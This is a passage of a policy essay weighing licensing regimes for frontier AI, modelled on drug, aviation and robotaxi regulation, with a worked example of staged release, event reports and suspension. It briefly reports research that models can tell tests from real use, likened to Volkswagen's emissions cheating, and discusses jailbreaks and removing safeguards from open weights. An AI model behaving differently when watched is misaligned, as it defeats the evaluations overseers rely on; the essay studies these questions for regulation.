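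Most proposals for licensing AI borrow from medicine. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, takes the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. The FDA requires drug companies to show that their products are safe and effective, and it reviews evidence at several stages of development. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to have similar access to the most capable AI models, with the burden of proof on the developer.

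Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. *An FDA for AI?* (2024) identifies several ways in which FDA-style approval fits AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since a developer keeps changing a model and other companies adapt it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and those harms may spread from one user to others. Responsibility is divided among the companies that build, host and use a model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

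A license is much more useful when the product is well defined, as robotaxis show. A Shanghai permit can specify the car, the software, the streets and the hours. A general-purpose model has no similarly defined area of operation, because its users can ask for a birthday poem or working malware through the same text box.

Neel Guha and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that licensing requires agreed standards and expert officials, and that the government has too little of either. Licensing can also protect large companies that can afford the process. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing the development of models would concentrate power in a few companies, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. Regulating uses is sensible for loan decisions and medical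 advice, but less convincing for a model that helps someone build a weapon, because punishment comes after the damage.

Aviation is the usual example of licensing that works, but it too depends on independent examiners. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's staff and computers would be even less able to notice an omission, because aviation inspectors at least had decades of experience with earlier aircraft.

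Frontier AI also lacks a measure of harm as clear as the crash. Waymo's rate of injuries per mile can be compared with that of human drivers because police forces and insurers have counted crashes for generations. There is no comparable count of how often people succeed in carrying out cyberattacks without AI, or of how much a model raises that number. Hospitals see people injured in crashes, but a person who gets a dangerous answer from a model has no reason to report it.

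### A model release under robotaxi rules

Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model that writes excellent software and can also find vulnerabilities in other people's, and plans to sell access to it over the internet. Suppose too that a regulator had the powers over this model that Pingshan, Shanghai and California have over driverless taxis.

**Closed testing.** The regulator's staff get the model for 30 days and try to make it write attack code. This step carries over well, since testers, like examiners on a closed track, can repeat a test a thousand times. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the formula that gave the limit on crash rates puts the success rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But that assumes later attempts resemble the tested ones. Attackers, unlike potholes, study the system, invent new methods and share them. Once one person posts a method that works,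 the success rate for everybody who copies it may approach 100%.

A model may also behave differently in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real use much better than chance. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to reduce their emissions if the software detected a laboratory test. In that case, engineers had written the deception into the code, where investigators could find it.

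Under a staged permit with a usage cap, the regulator would let the company serve only 100,000 people at first. A company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce this cap more easily than Shanghai can count taxis, because every user needs an account. The cap works for faults that affect users at random. Suppose one user in 50,000 receives dangerously wrong medical advice. The first stage would produce about two cases on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. The company could then correct the fault before the model reached 100 million people, about 2,000 of whom would otherwise get such advice.

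The cap on users does little to prevent deliberate misuse. If one person in ten million would use the model for a serious attack, the chance that the first 100,000 users include such a person is only about 1%, so the trial would almost certainly end without an attack. A release to 100 million people would then include about ten such users. A taxi can hit only the people near it, but one person with working attack code can hit thousands of computers. For this risk, selecting users matters more than limiting their number, and Anthropic took that approach with Mythos 5.

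Staged licensing also requires a product that stays largely the same during each stage. Shanghai makes companies get approval before they materially change a taxi's software, but AI companies adjust models and filters constantly. If each filter change needed approval, the reviews would delay repairs the regulator wanted. The regulator could exempt changes that only block more requests, and review those that add abilities or remove safeguards.

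**Event reports.** The company keeps records of conversations and reports serious events within a day. Keeping these records is feasible, as Anthropic already requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, the same minimum period that Shenzhen sets for a car's recording. Defining a serious event is harder. California can define hard braking by a number, but there is no agreed scale for a "jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one that would score how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

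The technique in the Amazon report might have scored low on such a scale, if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator with the scale could have asked for a correction within a week instead of shutting the model off. But the companies that wrote the scale would also be judged by it, so a regulator should at least set the level at which a company must act.

A suspension order carries over to frontier AI better than almost any other part of robotaxi licensing, because a company can switch off a model the same day and has no stranded vehicles to recover. The partial restrictions that California can now place on a fleet carry over less well. Officials can keep taxis out of one district because each car tracks its location, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to shut down access for everyone. Restrictions by function are more realistic. A regulator could require a company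 to block security work on its model while still allowing translation and ordinary coding, although this would also block some harmless requests.

An order also has less effect when rivals offer the same ability. Suspending Cruise took its faulty software off California's streets, but Anthropic says Fable's users could have found the same vulnerabilities with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The regulator would need to know what other models can do before it could judge the order's effect.

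Wuhan brought its robotaxis back in a few outer districts first, some with staff on board. Mythos 5 returned in a similar way, to a set of American organizations before others, while Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide in a single step. In this example, the regulator would publish a condition for return that the company must show its new filter stops both the reported attack and variations the company has not seen. Without the test on unseen variations, the correction could fail as Waymo's school-bus update did.

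If the company publishes the model's weights instead of selling access, pre-release testing still works, perhaps better, because the testers have exactly what everyone else will get. Almost all the controls that apply after release stop working. The company cannot see or cap the model's users or collect records from computers it does not own, and anyone with a copy can try to train the safeguards out of it. A suspension order would remove the download page but not the copies, some of which would already be in other countries. Oversight therefore depends almost entirely on the check before publication, and neither China nor the United States requires one that tests whether a model can help with hacking or weapons.
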